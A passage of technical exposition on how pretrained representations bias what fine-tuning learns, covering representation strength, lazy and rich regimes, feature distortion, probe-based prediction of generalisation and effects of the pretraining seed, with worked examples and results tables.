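A pretrained model has already learned many features, so the ones that were hard to learn might now be as easy to use as the others. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested a version of this idea by training networks to output several unrelated features at once, each through a separate output. In the simplest case, the easy feature was the value of one input bit, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other bits were 1.

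The network learned both features perfectly. Its last layer before the output represented them very unequally, however. The measure was the share of the variation in activations that a feature explains,

R² = 1 − E‖W f(x) − φ(x)‖² / E‖φ(x)‖²,

where φ(x) is the representation of input x with the average representation subtracted, f(x) is the feature's value and W is the best linear map from one to the other. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variation and the hard one about 5%.

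Learning order caused part of the gap. When the network learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more. The rest seems to arise because a nonlinear feature can be computed in many ways, which spreads its effect over several patterns of activity. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern related to its four bits, the gap disappeared.

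Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variation than equally difficult ones present in 50%. This is partly because a feature that shifts the activations by a fixed distance contributes variation in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is how often it is present. That is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one, even if the network represents both in the same way. Transformers that gave several answers in sequence also represented the features they reported earlier more strongly near the output.

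The effect of complexity has exceptions. Image networks with residual connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour faster. But the same type of network favoured colour and texture over shape when each image contained three objects and there were fewer possible answers.

To test whether the strength of a feature's representation affects later learning, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these representations. The easy and hard features predicted the new label equally well, and the test data separated them. The classifiers used both features equally when both were only weakly predictive, but relied much more on the easy one when both were highly predictive. The hard feature's complexity no longer directly explains this preference, because the original network had already done the difficult computation and its own output layer could read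 either feature with a linear rule. A classifier can use a strongly represented feature with smaller weights, as if the feature had been amplified. This test is closer to fine-tuning than the earlier ones, but the networks were small and the new classifiers could not change the representation.

These differences in strength can also mislead researchers who study what a network computes. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. The first two directions separated the inputs entirely by the easy feature, so a plot of them would look as if the network had not learned the hard one. Comparisons between networks were also misleading, because networks that computed the same hard features could look less like one another than like networks that computed only easy features.

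A linear probe could recover both features perfectly, although one explained about ten times as much variation as the other. When a probe can recover two features perfectly, its accuracy can't show which one a later classifier will rely on more.

### How pretraining data make features easier

The frequency effect that Lampinen and colleagues found in small networks has a parallel in language models. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues studied 24 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's largest. For each kind, they tested whether one linear map, o ≈ Ws + b, could turn the model's representation of the subject (s) into its representation of the answer (o). If so, they could use the map to edit one subject's representation so that the model gave another subject's answer. Their main measure of linear structure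 was the share of edits that succeeded.

The share of edits that succeeded had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subject and answer appeared together in the pretraining text, compared with 0.66 for how often the subject appeared at all and 0.59 for the answer. On average, edits succeeded more than 90% of the time once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whose training Merullo and colleagues could follow, this held at whatever point in training the count was reached, so sufficiently common kinds of fact already had a linear form early in pretraining.

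A model can know a fact without representing it this way. OLMo-7B named the constellation of a star correctly 84% of the time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. Testing accuracy alone would therefore miss a difference in how the model stores its knowledge.

Merullo and colleagues did not change the frequencies, and common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways. They also did not test whether fine-tuned models prefer features with linear structure. Their results support frequency as a cause of linear structure, but its effect on which features models prefer is still inferred from smaller experiments.

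Diversity can matter as well as frequency. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch to continue patterns. After an example such as "cat dog dog", the model saw two new words and had to repeat the second. After "cat dog cat", it had to repeat the first. The words were arbitrary tokens, so the answer depended on the pattern rather than on what the words meant.

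In some versions, half the words appeared only in the first role and half only in the second, so a model could learn either the pattern or a list of each word's role. Li and Webb then tested the models with the roles reversed. Models trained with 100 words failed, while models trained with a larger vocabulary passed. The list predicted the training answers perfectly in both cases. A likely reason for the difference is the list's length. It needs about one bit per word, so it grows from about 100 bits for 100 words to about 10,000 bits for 10,000 words, while the description of the pattern stays the same length.

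Li and Webb also looked for an internal representation of the pattern that was independent of the words. They swapped the representation of one pattern for the other and recorded how often the model's answer changed accordingly. With unbiased word roles, more varied data raised this rate sharply:

| What varied | Less diverse | More diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
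| Vocabulary, with two patterns | 100 words: 5% | 500 words: close to 100% |
| Patterns, with 100 words | 2 patterns: 5% | 10 patterns: 95% |

Models with small vocabularies developed such a representation if training continued long after they had solved the task. Architecture mattered much less. Transformers that lacked some features that seemed useful for symbolic reasoning still reached rates of about 90% to 100%, and plain fully connected networks showed the same signs.

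More varied data might therefore have changed the result of McCoy, Frank and Linzen. Their networks needed built-in tree structure to learn hierarchical grammar consistently from a 75-word language. However, the tasks differ greatly, and Li and Webb trained on one narrow problem rather than general text.

### Whether "simple" has one meaning

Different measures of simplicity often agree. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's compressibility correlated with the length of the shortest logical formula for it and with how rarely its output changed when one input changed. They also found differences between the measures, and left open which one best describes regularities in real data.

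Parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs are 1, shows how far description length and sensitivity can diverge as measures of simplicity. A one-line program can compute it for any number of inputs, but changing any single input always changes the answer, so parity is as sensitive as a function can be. Parity is hard for standard networks to learn, whereas a bias towards short programs would make it easy.

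What is simple also depends on what a network can already compute. XOR is the parity of two inputs, and no weighted sum of the inputs separates its two cases. Suppose that earlier training has given a network one unit that computes "X or Y" and another that computes "X and Y":

| X | Y | X or Y | X and Y | First unit minus second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
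| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This network can compute XOR by giving its two units weights of 1 and −1, so a rule that is nonlinear in the inputs is linear in the units. An untrained network would have to learn both units first.

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, also depends on a starting point, which is the programming language. Switching languages can change this length by up to some constant. The constant hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it can change which of two short rules is simpler. Pretraining resembles adding a library of functions to the language, which shortens any rule that uses them.

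The experiments on grammar fit this account. Mueller and colleagues found that T5 favoured hierarchical rules only with its pretrained weights, so which rule was easier to learn depended on the weights and not just on the architecture. However, neither they nor Warstadt and colleagues showed that the pretrained models reused particular components. Pretraining could also have strengthened otherwise weak representations of grammatical features.

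The claim that models prefer simple rules risks becoming circular if "simple" means only "easy for this model". Arguments that training will favour simple goals face the same problem. To avoid it, researchers have to measure how easy each feature is to use before they know which one the model will use, and they have to do so in the model whose behaviour they want to predict. Hermann and Lampinen did this by probing networks before training. For a fine-tuned language model, the relevant starting point is the pretrained network, where a feature that was once hard to compute may already be readable and strong.

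## How fine-tuning turns a representation into a preference

The simplest way to adapt a pretrained model is to freeze its weights and train a new linear output layer on its representation. If two features fit the new labels equally well, the new layer relies mostly on the one the model represents more strongly. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the representation too, so its result also depends on how far the pretrained weights move and which move fastest.

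### A frozen representation

Take the red circles and blue squares again. Code colour as +1 for red and −1 for blue, and shape as +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. Suppose that a pretrained model represents colour with strength 3 and shape with strength 1, so that a red circle becomes the vector (3, 1) and a blue square becomes (−3, −1). The new layer multiplies the two numbers by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. It should output +1 for red circles and −1 for blue squares, and both kinds of example impose the same condition:

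3w₁ + w₂ = 1.

The pure colour rule (1/3, 0) and the pure shape rule (0, 1) both satisfy the condition, but gradient descent starting from zero reaches neither. Each step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, and every input is (3, 1) or its negative, so the weights stay in the ratio 3 to 1. For weights (3a, a), the condition becomes 10a = 1, which gives weights of 0.3 and 0.1. This is also the shortest weight vector that fits, because any other solution differs from it by a vector at right angles to (3, 1), which adds length.

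Colour then contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the output and shape contributes 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. On a blue circle the layer outputs −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, so it follows the colour. In general, if two features have strengths s₁ and s₂, the first gets a share of s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²). The strengths are squared because a stronger feature has both larger activations and a larger weight. A feature only twice as strong as the other therefore gets 80% of the output.

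Adding a single red square with label −1 would change the solution to the pure shape rule, because it adds the condition 3w₁ − w₂ = −1 and only that rule satisfies both conditions. But a real training run may stop before it reaches that solution. With a squared-error loss and 1% counterexamples, gradient descent shifts the balance from colour to shape about 280 times more slowly than it fits the common examples.

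### Lazy and rich training

If fine-tuning moves every weight only slightly, the whole network behaves like such a linear layer. For a small change in the weights from θ₀ to θ, the output is

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where ∇f lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. These sensitivities stay nearly constant, so they act as fixed features, and the changes in the weights take the place of w₁ and w₂. Theorists call this the lazy regime. In the rich regime, training reshapes the representation itself. For very wide networks, the regime depends on the scale of the initial weights, the learning rate and the width, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains.

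In the lazy regime, the effect of training depends on the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀),

which measures how much a training step on input x′ changes the output for input x. If fine-tuning were always lazy, researchers could work out from the pretrained network alone which rule it would learn from a given dataset.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this account on RoBERTa in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label and phrased each task as filling in a blank. For a film review, they added a phrase such as "It was" and compared the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible". On 12 of the tasks, a classifier that used only the fixed kernel did about as well as fine-tuning.

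Malladi and colleagues also compared the network before and after fine-tuning, because similar accuracy doesn't prove that fine-tuning is lazy. They required the linear approximation to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel to change little. Eight tasks consistently met both conditions, though the thresholds were somewhat arbitrary. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On one task, sorting questions by type, the added prompt was just a colon, and with 16 examples per label the kernel reached 56% accuracy while fine-tuning reached 80%. Their explanation is that a good prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, so the model needs to change only slightly.

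Later work suggests that lazy training is a useful approximation for language models, but Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) note in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that ordinary fine-tuning is not always lazy. They made it lazy by adding a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖². Properties of the kernel then correlated strongly with the results of LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weight matrices.

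*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changed in size during fine-tuning but hardly in direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the old and new kernels. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly amplifies features the model already has. But a cosine of 0.99 allows a new component about 14% as large as the whole kernel, which could be enough to change the role of a weak feature.

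### Pretrained weights as a penalty

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives exactly what a very simple network learns in both regimes. It extends a theory from *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023).

The model is a diagonal linear network, in which each input feature has its own first-layer weight w and second-layer weight v. The feature's coefficient in the output is their product, β = vw. (Each feature has two such paths, one for positive and one for negative coefficients, so β can start at zero without stopping the learning.) The output is linear in the input, but training is nonlinear because, for a given gradient with respect to β, β changes at a rate proportional to w² + v². Coefficients of features with large weights therefore change faster, and those weights grow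 during learning. This feedback can concentrate learning on a few features.

Training has two stages:

1. The network learns the pretraining task until it makes no errors. Call a feature's coefficient at this point b.
2. The first-layer weights carry over, except for an adjustment that makes the two paths equal and so resets the output to zero. The second-layer weights restart from a constant γ. The network then trains on the new task, again until it makes no errors.

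Two properties of the weights at the very start of pretraining also matter. The absolute scale is c = w² + v², and the relative scale is λ = (w² − v²)/c, which is positive if the first layer starts with larger weights than the second. (This λ is unrelated to the penalty strength above.)

Anguita and colleagues proved that, among all the coefficients that fit the new data, fine-tuning finds those with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for one feature is

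q(β) = (√k/4) × [1 − √(1 + 4β²/k) + (2β/√k) arcsinh(2β/√k)].

Pretraining affects this formula only through k, which differs between features. When γ is zero,

√k = 2(1 + λ)(c + √(c² + b²)).

A feature with a large pretrained coefficient b has a large k, which lowers the penalty for using it. Raising γ adds the same amount, γ², to √k for every feature, so it weakens the influence of pretraining.

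The function q interpolates between two familiar penalties. When β is small compared with √k, q is close to β²/(2√k), a squared penalty. When β is much larger than √k, q grows almost in proportion to the absolute value of β.

Now suppose that pretraining left colour with a coefficient of 3 and shape with a coefficient of 1, and that the two features have equal size in the input and always agree in the new data. Their new coefficients must add up to 1. At the cheapest split, moving a little weight from one feature to the other no longer lowers the total, so both penalties have the same slope. The slope of q is ½ arcsinh(2β/√k), so the coefficients must be in the ratio √k(colour) : √k(shape). With γ at zero, the factor 2(1 + λ) cancels, and the shares depend only on c:

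| Absolute scale c | Share of colour | Share of shape |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a small c, the result is the same as minimising β₁²/3 + β₂²/1, where each squared coefficient is divided by its pretrained value. Colour's share is 0.75, compared with 0.9 for the frozen representation, because the 3 is now the product of two layers' weights. When c is close to 0, each of those weights is about √3. The reset keeps only the first layer, so the feature's strength is √3, and the shares, which are in the ratio of the squared strengths, are 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. With a large c, the initial weights outweigh what pretraining learned, and the shares become equal.

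### Sparsity against dependence on pretraining

The absolute-value penalty is the same for every non-negative split between two interchangeable features. Shares of 0.75 and 0.25 give a total penalty of 1, as do 0.5 and 0.5, or 1 and 0. In a real network, k is never exactly zero, and the small remaining difference between the features breaks the tie.

This penalty matters when one feature can do the work of several. Suppose that half of the training examples have a new feature together with one old feature, and the other half have the new feature together with a different old one. The correct output is always 1. The network could use the new feature alone or both old ones, and the three penalties give different answers:

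| Penalty | New feature | Each old feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Squared, divided by pretrained weights of 0.1 (new) and 1 (old) | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Absolute value | 1 | 0 |

A test input with only the new feature would therefore produce an output of 0.67, 0.17 or 1, although all three solutions fit the training data perfectly.

Anguita and colleagues describe such differences with two measures from Lippl and Lindsey, the ℓ-order and pretraining dependence. The ℓ-order is the percentage change in a feature's penalty when its new coefficient grows by 1%. It is 2 for a squared penalty and 1 for an absolute-value penalty, which favours sparse solutions (those that use few features). Pretraining dependence is the percentage change in the penalty when the pretrained coefficient grows by 1%. It is −1 if the penalty is inversely proportional to that coefficient and 0 if pretraining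 makes no difference.

An ideal learner might combine an ℓ-order of 1 with a pretraining dependence of −1, so that it reused old features but only the few it needed. The formulas rule this out:

pretraining dependence = κ × (1 − ℓ-order)/2,

where κ lies between 0 and 2 and measures how strongly k depends on the pretrained coefficient. When the ℓ-order is exactly 1, the dependence is therefore 0. The sum of the two measures always lies between 1 and 2. In the special case that Lippl and Lindsey studied, with tiny balanced initial weights and γ at zero, the sum is exactly 1, so any gain in sparsity costs an equal amount of dependence on pretraining.

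Three limiting cases and the region between them make up the four regimes:

| Regime | Penalty | ℓ-order | Pretraining dependence | Shares for pretrained weights of 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, pretraining-independent | absolute value | 1 | 0 | all non-negative splits tied |
| Lazy, pretraining-dependent | squared, divided by pretrained weight | 2 | −1 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Lazy, pretraining-independent | squared | 2 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
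| Rich, pretraining-dependent | intermediate | below 2 | below 0 | 0.75 and 0.25 if c is tiny and γ is zero |

Changing the relative scale λ moves a network between the first two regimes through the fourth. For a feature whose new coefficient equals its pretrained one, with c close to 0 and γ = 0, the ℓ-order is 1.89 and the dependence is −0.89 at λ = 0. At λ = −0.99, they are 1.23 and −0.23. When λ is close to −1, the second layer holds most of what pretraining learned, and the reset discards it. The remaining first-layer weights are small and have to grow again during fine-tuning, which produces the rich behaviour.

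In this model, λ has no effect on the function that the network learns in pretraining. Two networks with different λ can therefore behave identically after pretraining and still learn different rules from the same fine-tuning data. Testing the pretrained model's outputs would not reveal this difference, which lies in how the function is divided between the two layers.

Which regime generalises best depends on the new task. Anguita and colleagues calculated the expected error with a technique from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, and the results matched simulations of networks with 5,000 input features. The lazy, pretraining-dependent regime was best when the new task used exactly the same features as pretraining, and the rich, pretraining-dependent regime was best when it used a subset of them. When the tasks shared no features, networks close to the rich, pretraining-independent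 regime did best. A negative λ could also help on fully overlapping tasks if pretraining had used too little data, because the network then had to correct what it had learned.

### Tests in larger networks

Anguita and colleagues then looked for the same effects in ResNet-18, a standard image network. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, and fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart. To imitate a negative λ, they shrank the initial weights of all but the last stage of the network. This improved accuracy after fine-tuning, although the amount of shrinking had no consistent effect. Larger initial weights throughout the network lowered accuracy, and smaller final-layer weights at the start of fine-tuning helped with a moderate number of examples.

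The internal representations also changed as the theory predicts for the rich, pretraining-dependent regime. In the network's last stage, activations varied along fewer directions after fine-tuning than before, and nearly all of these directions came from the pretrained representation. Smaller early weights still helped with a different optimiser, though slightly less. They also helped when the team pretrained on 60 categories instead of 98, and when they fine-tuned on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

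The experiments also covered a different architecture, a small transformer pretrained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after a fixed value called the modulus, like hours on a clock. Pretraining covered addition and multiplication with moduli of 33, 145 and 194. Fine-tuning used these moduli and six new ones, three of which shared prime factors with the originals. Smaller initial weights in the input layer generally lowered the error. Moduli with only new prime factors were noticeably harder.

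Lippl and Lindsey had earlier tried something simpler, multiplying all the weights by a constant after pretraining. A factor below 1 improved ResNet-18's performance on the same kind of CIFAR-100 task. Vision transformers already showed signs of selecting a subset of their pretrained features, and scaling their weights either up or down made them perform worse. The best factor therefore depends on the architecture, and the theory of small networks can't yet predict it.

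Anguita and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only two-layer diagonal networks, while ResNets are nonlinear and have residual connections and other components the theory omits. They also did not control how many features the image tasks needed or how many they shared with pretraining. The experiments measured accuracy on ordinary test data, so they support the theory's account of when fine-tuning generalises well. They did not make two features compete, and the predicted shares of 0.75 and 0.25 remain untested in a large pretrained model.

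### When fine-tuning distorts good features

The theory so far concerns features that appear in the fine-tuning data, but fine-tuning can also damage a model's behaviour on features missing from those data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows how this happens in two-layer linear networks.

In a simple example, an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced a perfect representation, r = x₁ + x₂, so the new output layer only has to learn to multiply r by 2. However, x₂ is zero in every training example.

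- If the representation is frozen, the output layer learns the factor 2 from x₁ alone, and the model is also right about x₂.
- If all the weights train together and the output layer starts from zero, the error shrinks from both sides. The output weight rises to about 1.25 and the representation's weight on x₁ rises from 1 to about 1.60. Their product is 2, so the model fits the training data. The weight on x₂ never receives a gradient and stays at 1, so the model computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂.

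Fine-tuning changed only part of a representation that had been perfect, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion. Internò and colleagues suspected similar damage in the fine-tuned orbital transformer.

The comparison used ten pairs of image datasets, each with a training source and a different test source. For example, one model learned from sketches and then classified photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. The third method in the table trains the output layer first, with the rest of the model frozen, and then fine-tunes everything.

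| Method | Average accuracy, same source | Average accuracy, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The combined method works in the small case above because the output weight is already 2 when full fine-tuning begins, so there is no error to correct. In the real networks, it changed the representations 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. Stopping ordinary fine-tuning early did not work as well. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the output layer alone.

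Full fine-tuning did better than a frozen representation on the two test sets that closely resembled the training source. It could also do better when the pretrained features were worse. Fine-tuning therefore does harm only when the features are good and the shift from the training data is large.

Preserving pretrained features doesn't ensure that a model relies on the right one. In this section's first example, the representation was completely frozen, but the output layer still relied on colour for 90% of its output. If a competing feature is stronger than the target feature, a method that preserves the representation also preserves that advantage.

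*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared several fine-tuning methods and found no trade-off between accuracy and out-of-distribution robustness, which closely followed accuracy. Fine-tuning therefore does not always cause the drop that Kumar and colleagues measured. However, robustness to adversarial inputs, which attackers alter to cause errors, rose at first and then declined as fine-tuning continued.

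The remedy of training the output layer first works well if the pretrained features are sufficient for the new task, but the task may need a feature that the model lacks. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a network that has learned all but one of the features it needs. Training the output layer first adjusts the weights on the old features to make up for the missing one. Full fine-tuning then starts from these wrong weights and distorts the old features. Fine-tuning all layers at the same rate also distorts them.

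Boursier and Flammarion's solution is to train both layers throughout but make the output layer learn much faster, so that the output weights readjust as the new feature develops. A hidden unit's direction changes at a rate inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a tiny unused unit turns towards the missing feature while the large pretrained units barely move. They proved that this procedure finds the new feature from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, however many features the network already has. The same amount of data isn't enough for a network that starts from random weights. The proof assumes that the features are at right angles and that pretraining learned the old ones perfectly. It holds in the limit where the output layer learns infinitely faster than the hidden layer.

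## Predicting generalisation from representations and testing the cause

If fine-tuning mostly builds on what a model already represents, its outcome should be predictable from the pretrained model alone. Lovering and colleagues could not test this because their measure of extractability required fine-tuning. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) uses probes on frozen models to predict which facts will support new learning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) compares models that differ only in their seed, then alters the representations to see whether generalisation changes too.

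### Relabelled facts

Suppose a model has read that Mary grew up in France, went to French schools and writes books in French. It can infer that she is probably a native French speaker, even if it has never read that she is. Mehri and Schütze wanted to know which of a model's facts support such inferences. They call a fact active if the model can build new knowledge on it, and inert if the model can only recall it.

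To test this, they made new relations out of old ones. For example, they took the relation that links each place to its continent and replaced each continent with a random animal name, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia, so the new relation links Paris to "crab" and Tokyo to "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on the new relation for some places and then asked it about others. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich. The training sentences described emblems in an invented novel and never mentioned continents.

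Both a rule about continents and a list of places and animals fit this training set. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, so its accuracy on new places shows how far it learned the continent rule.

The experiment covered 11 open models, with 2 to 27 billion weights, and 70 relations, including companies' headquarters and the population of towns. Mehri and Schütze calculated accuracy separately for each possible answer and then averaged the results, so a model couldn't score well by always giving the most common answer.

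Their predictor, which they call pre-linearity, comes from the pretrained model's activations at the end of the subject's name. They kept only the 16 directions in which these activations varied most and rescaled them to equal variance:

zₖ = vₖ · (h − μ) / σₖ, for k = 1 to 16.

Here h is the vector of activations for one subject, μ is the average vector, vₖ is the k-th direction and σₖ is the standard deviation along it. A linear probe then predicted the original answer, such as the continent, from these 16 numbers. Each prediction came from a probe trained without that subject. Pre-linearity is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. With five continents, this baseline averages 20% accuracy, so a probe that averages 80% has a pre-linearity of 0.6.

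A feature that hardly affects the activations will mostly fall outside the top 16 directions. Pre-linearity therefore depends both on how strongly the model represents a feature and on whether a linear rule can recover it.

### Readability against recall

Pre-linearity predicted generalisation well in all 11 models. A relation could also generalise well for simpler reasons, so Mehri and Schütze calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related after removing the effect of others. The table gives the range across the models.

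| Controlling for | Correlation of pre-linearity with generalisation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Recall of the original facts | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Number of possible answers | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Number of subjects in the fine-tuning data | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Frequency of the subjects in pretraining text | 0.85 to 0.91 |
| All four | 0.70 to 0.82 |

Recall is the pretrained model's accuracy on the original question, such as which continent Paris is in. Its own correlation with generalisation was 0.63 to 0.74, but this fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after controlling for pre-linearity. The formula for a single control shows how this can happen:

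r(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose generalisation correlates at 0.90 with pre-linearity and 0.70 with recall, and the two predictors correlate at 0.60 with each other. Pre-linearity's correlation with generalisation falls to 0.84 after controlling for recall, while recall's falls to 0.46 after controlling for pre-linearity. Much of recall's predictive power would then come from its overlap with pre-linearity.

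The frequency control counts how often a subject appears in one open collection of text, but most of the models were not trained on that collection. It also ignores how often subject and answer appear together, the count that best predicted linear structure in Merullo and colleagues' study. Frequency could therefore still explain why some relations are linear in the first place.

The choice of labels had almost no effect on the correlation. On the smallest model, Mehri and Schütze replaced the animal labels with words from 13 other categories, such as artefacts and events, and the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. It also barely changed when they reassigned the labels at random and changed the fine-tuning seed.

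They then examined the 37,571 wrong answers that the fine-tuned models gave. If a model answers "zebra" for Munich, it has in effect placed Munich in Asia. For each error, they checked whether the probe had ranked the implied answer (here, Asia) among its top three, whether the pretrained model had done so, and whether simpler explanations fitted, such as a habit of giving the most common answer. When several explanations predicted the same wrong answer, they divided the credit equally among those explanations.

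The probe's top three answers matched 21.5% of the fine-tuned models' errors, compared with 8.8% when the wrong answers were shuffled between subjects. The pretrained model's top three matched 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. The fine-tuned models therefore tended to share the probe's mistakes about particular subjects, though the probe accounts for only about a fifth of all errors.

The main result is less surprising given that renaming the answers doesn't change the classification problem. A linear probe would separate "crab" places from "zebra" places exactly as well as it separates Europe from Asia. Apart from the wording of the prompt, pre-linearity is therefore the score that a simple classifier on the frozen representation would get on the new task. A developer could calculate it from the new labels alone, without knowing which old relation lies behind them. The experiment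 shows that full fine-tuning, which could have reshaped the representation, succeeds on mostly the same relations as the simple classifier would. This fits the evidence of Malladi and colleagues that fine-tuning a language model is often close to lazy.

Mehri and Schütze did not test cases where two relations fit the same training labels. If every training place labelled "crab" were both European and French-speaking, their results wouldn't show which property the model would use. Their 70 relations are all factual, so the finding may not extend to values or traits. They also measured linearity without changing it, so they could not show that it causes generalisation.

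### Models that differ only in their seed

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the new output layer's initial weights and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their accuracy on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. McCoy, Min and Linzen suspected that the differences would be even larger if each run had its own pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues later compared pretraining seeds.

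*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues about these 100 models. The models that used grammar and those that relied on word overlap lay in separate basins, which are regions of low loss in weight space, with a barrier of higher loss between them. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights, so this split arose during fine-tuning.

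Studying the effect of the pretraining seed requires many pretraining runs, which take a lot of compute for a language model. Yang and Park therefore used a small artificial world of 5,175 cities with known positions on a map. They trained six-layer transformers on statements about geometric relations, such as the distance between two cities. The text identified each city only by a code number and never gave its coordinates. A model that predicts these statements well has probably formed some kind of internal map.

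The new task was to give the signed angle between two lines, each running from one city to another. Each fine-tuning example used four cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test combined cities from both groups and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 degrees. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time, and always giving the best single answer would be right 10% of the time.

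The 278 pretrained models differed only in their seeds, and their final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band. After fine-tuning, their accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. These figures use each model's highest score at any point in fine-tuning, so they are somewhat optimistic. Even so, 216 models never exceeded 0.205, the level that Yang and Park required as evidence of generalisation, and only 15 reached 0.30. Most models did well on new questions of the kind they had trained on, with a median accuracy of 0.89.

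Pretraining loss poorly predicted which models would generalise. Its correlation with generalisation was −0.41, but the 10% of models with the lowest loss included only 2 of the best 15. In a stricter check, Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point in pretraining where each first reached the same loss. Accuracy on mixed groups still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, which explained 74% of the variation across 43 randomly chosen models fine-tuned ten times each. The exceptions were models with middling scores, one of which ranged from 0.09 to 0.31 depending on the fine-tuning seed. BERT may have been a similar borderline case for the swapped sentences, but the experiment included only one pretrained BERT, so we can't tell.

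Yang and Park pretrained a model with every combination of initial weights and data order from ten seeds to test which of the two makes a seed good. A seed's original score did not predict how well its initial weights would work with another data order, or its data order with other initial weights. Developers therefore can't expect the same benefit from reusing a good run's initial weights or data order alone.

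### Changing the representation

Yang and Park next tested whether differences in representation cause the differences in generalisation. They first added a vector computed from each city's true coordinates to the model's activations for that city, throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed groups rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, accuracy stayed at 0.17. The gain therefore came from the correct geometry rather than from an extra label for each city.

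This proves that a good map is sufficient for generalisation, but ordinary models have to form their own. Yang and Park therefore copied the representation of a model that generalised well, the teacher, into one that generalised badly, the recipient. They continued to train the recipient on ordinary pretraining text, adding the penalty

L = ‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²,

where h₅ is the vector of activations after the fifth layer, θ stands for the recipient's weights and θ_teacher for the teacher's. The text contained no examples of the new task. They then fine-tuned the recipient on that task with the penalty still in place. This is representation distillation. For comparison, they used standard distillation, which trains the recipient to give the same next-token probabilities as the teacher on the same text.

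The table gives accuracy on mixed groups after fine-tuning. The last column is for a model whose pretraining text never related an American city to a city elsewhere.

| Treatment | Poor model A | Poor model B | Model with groups kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

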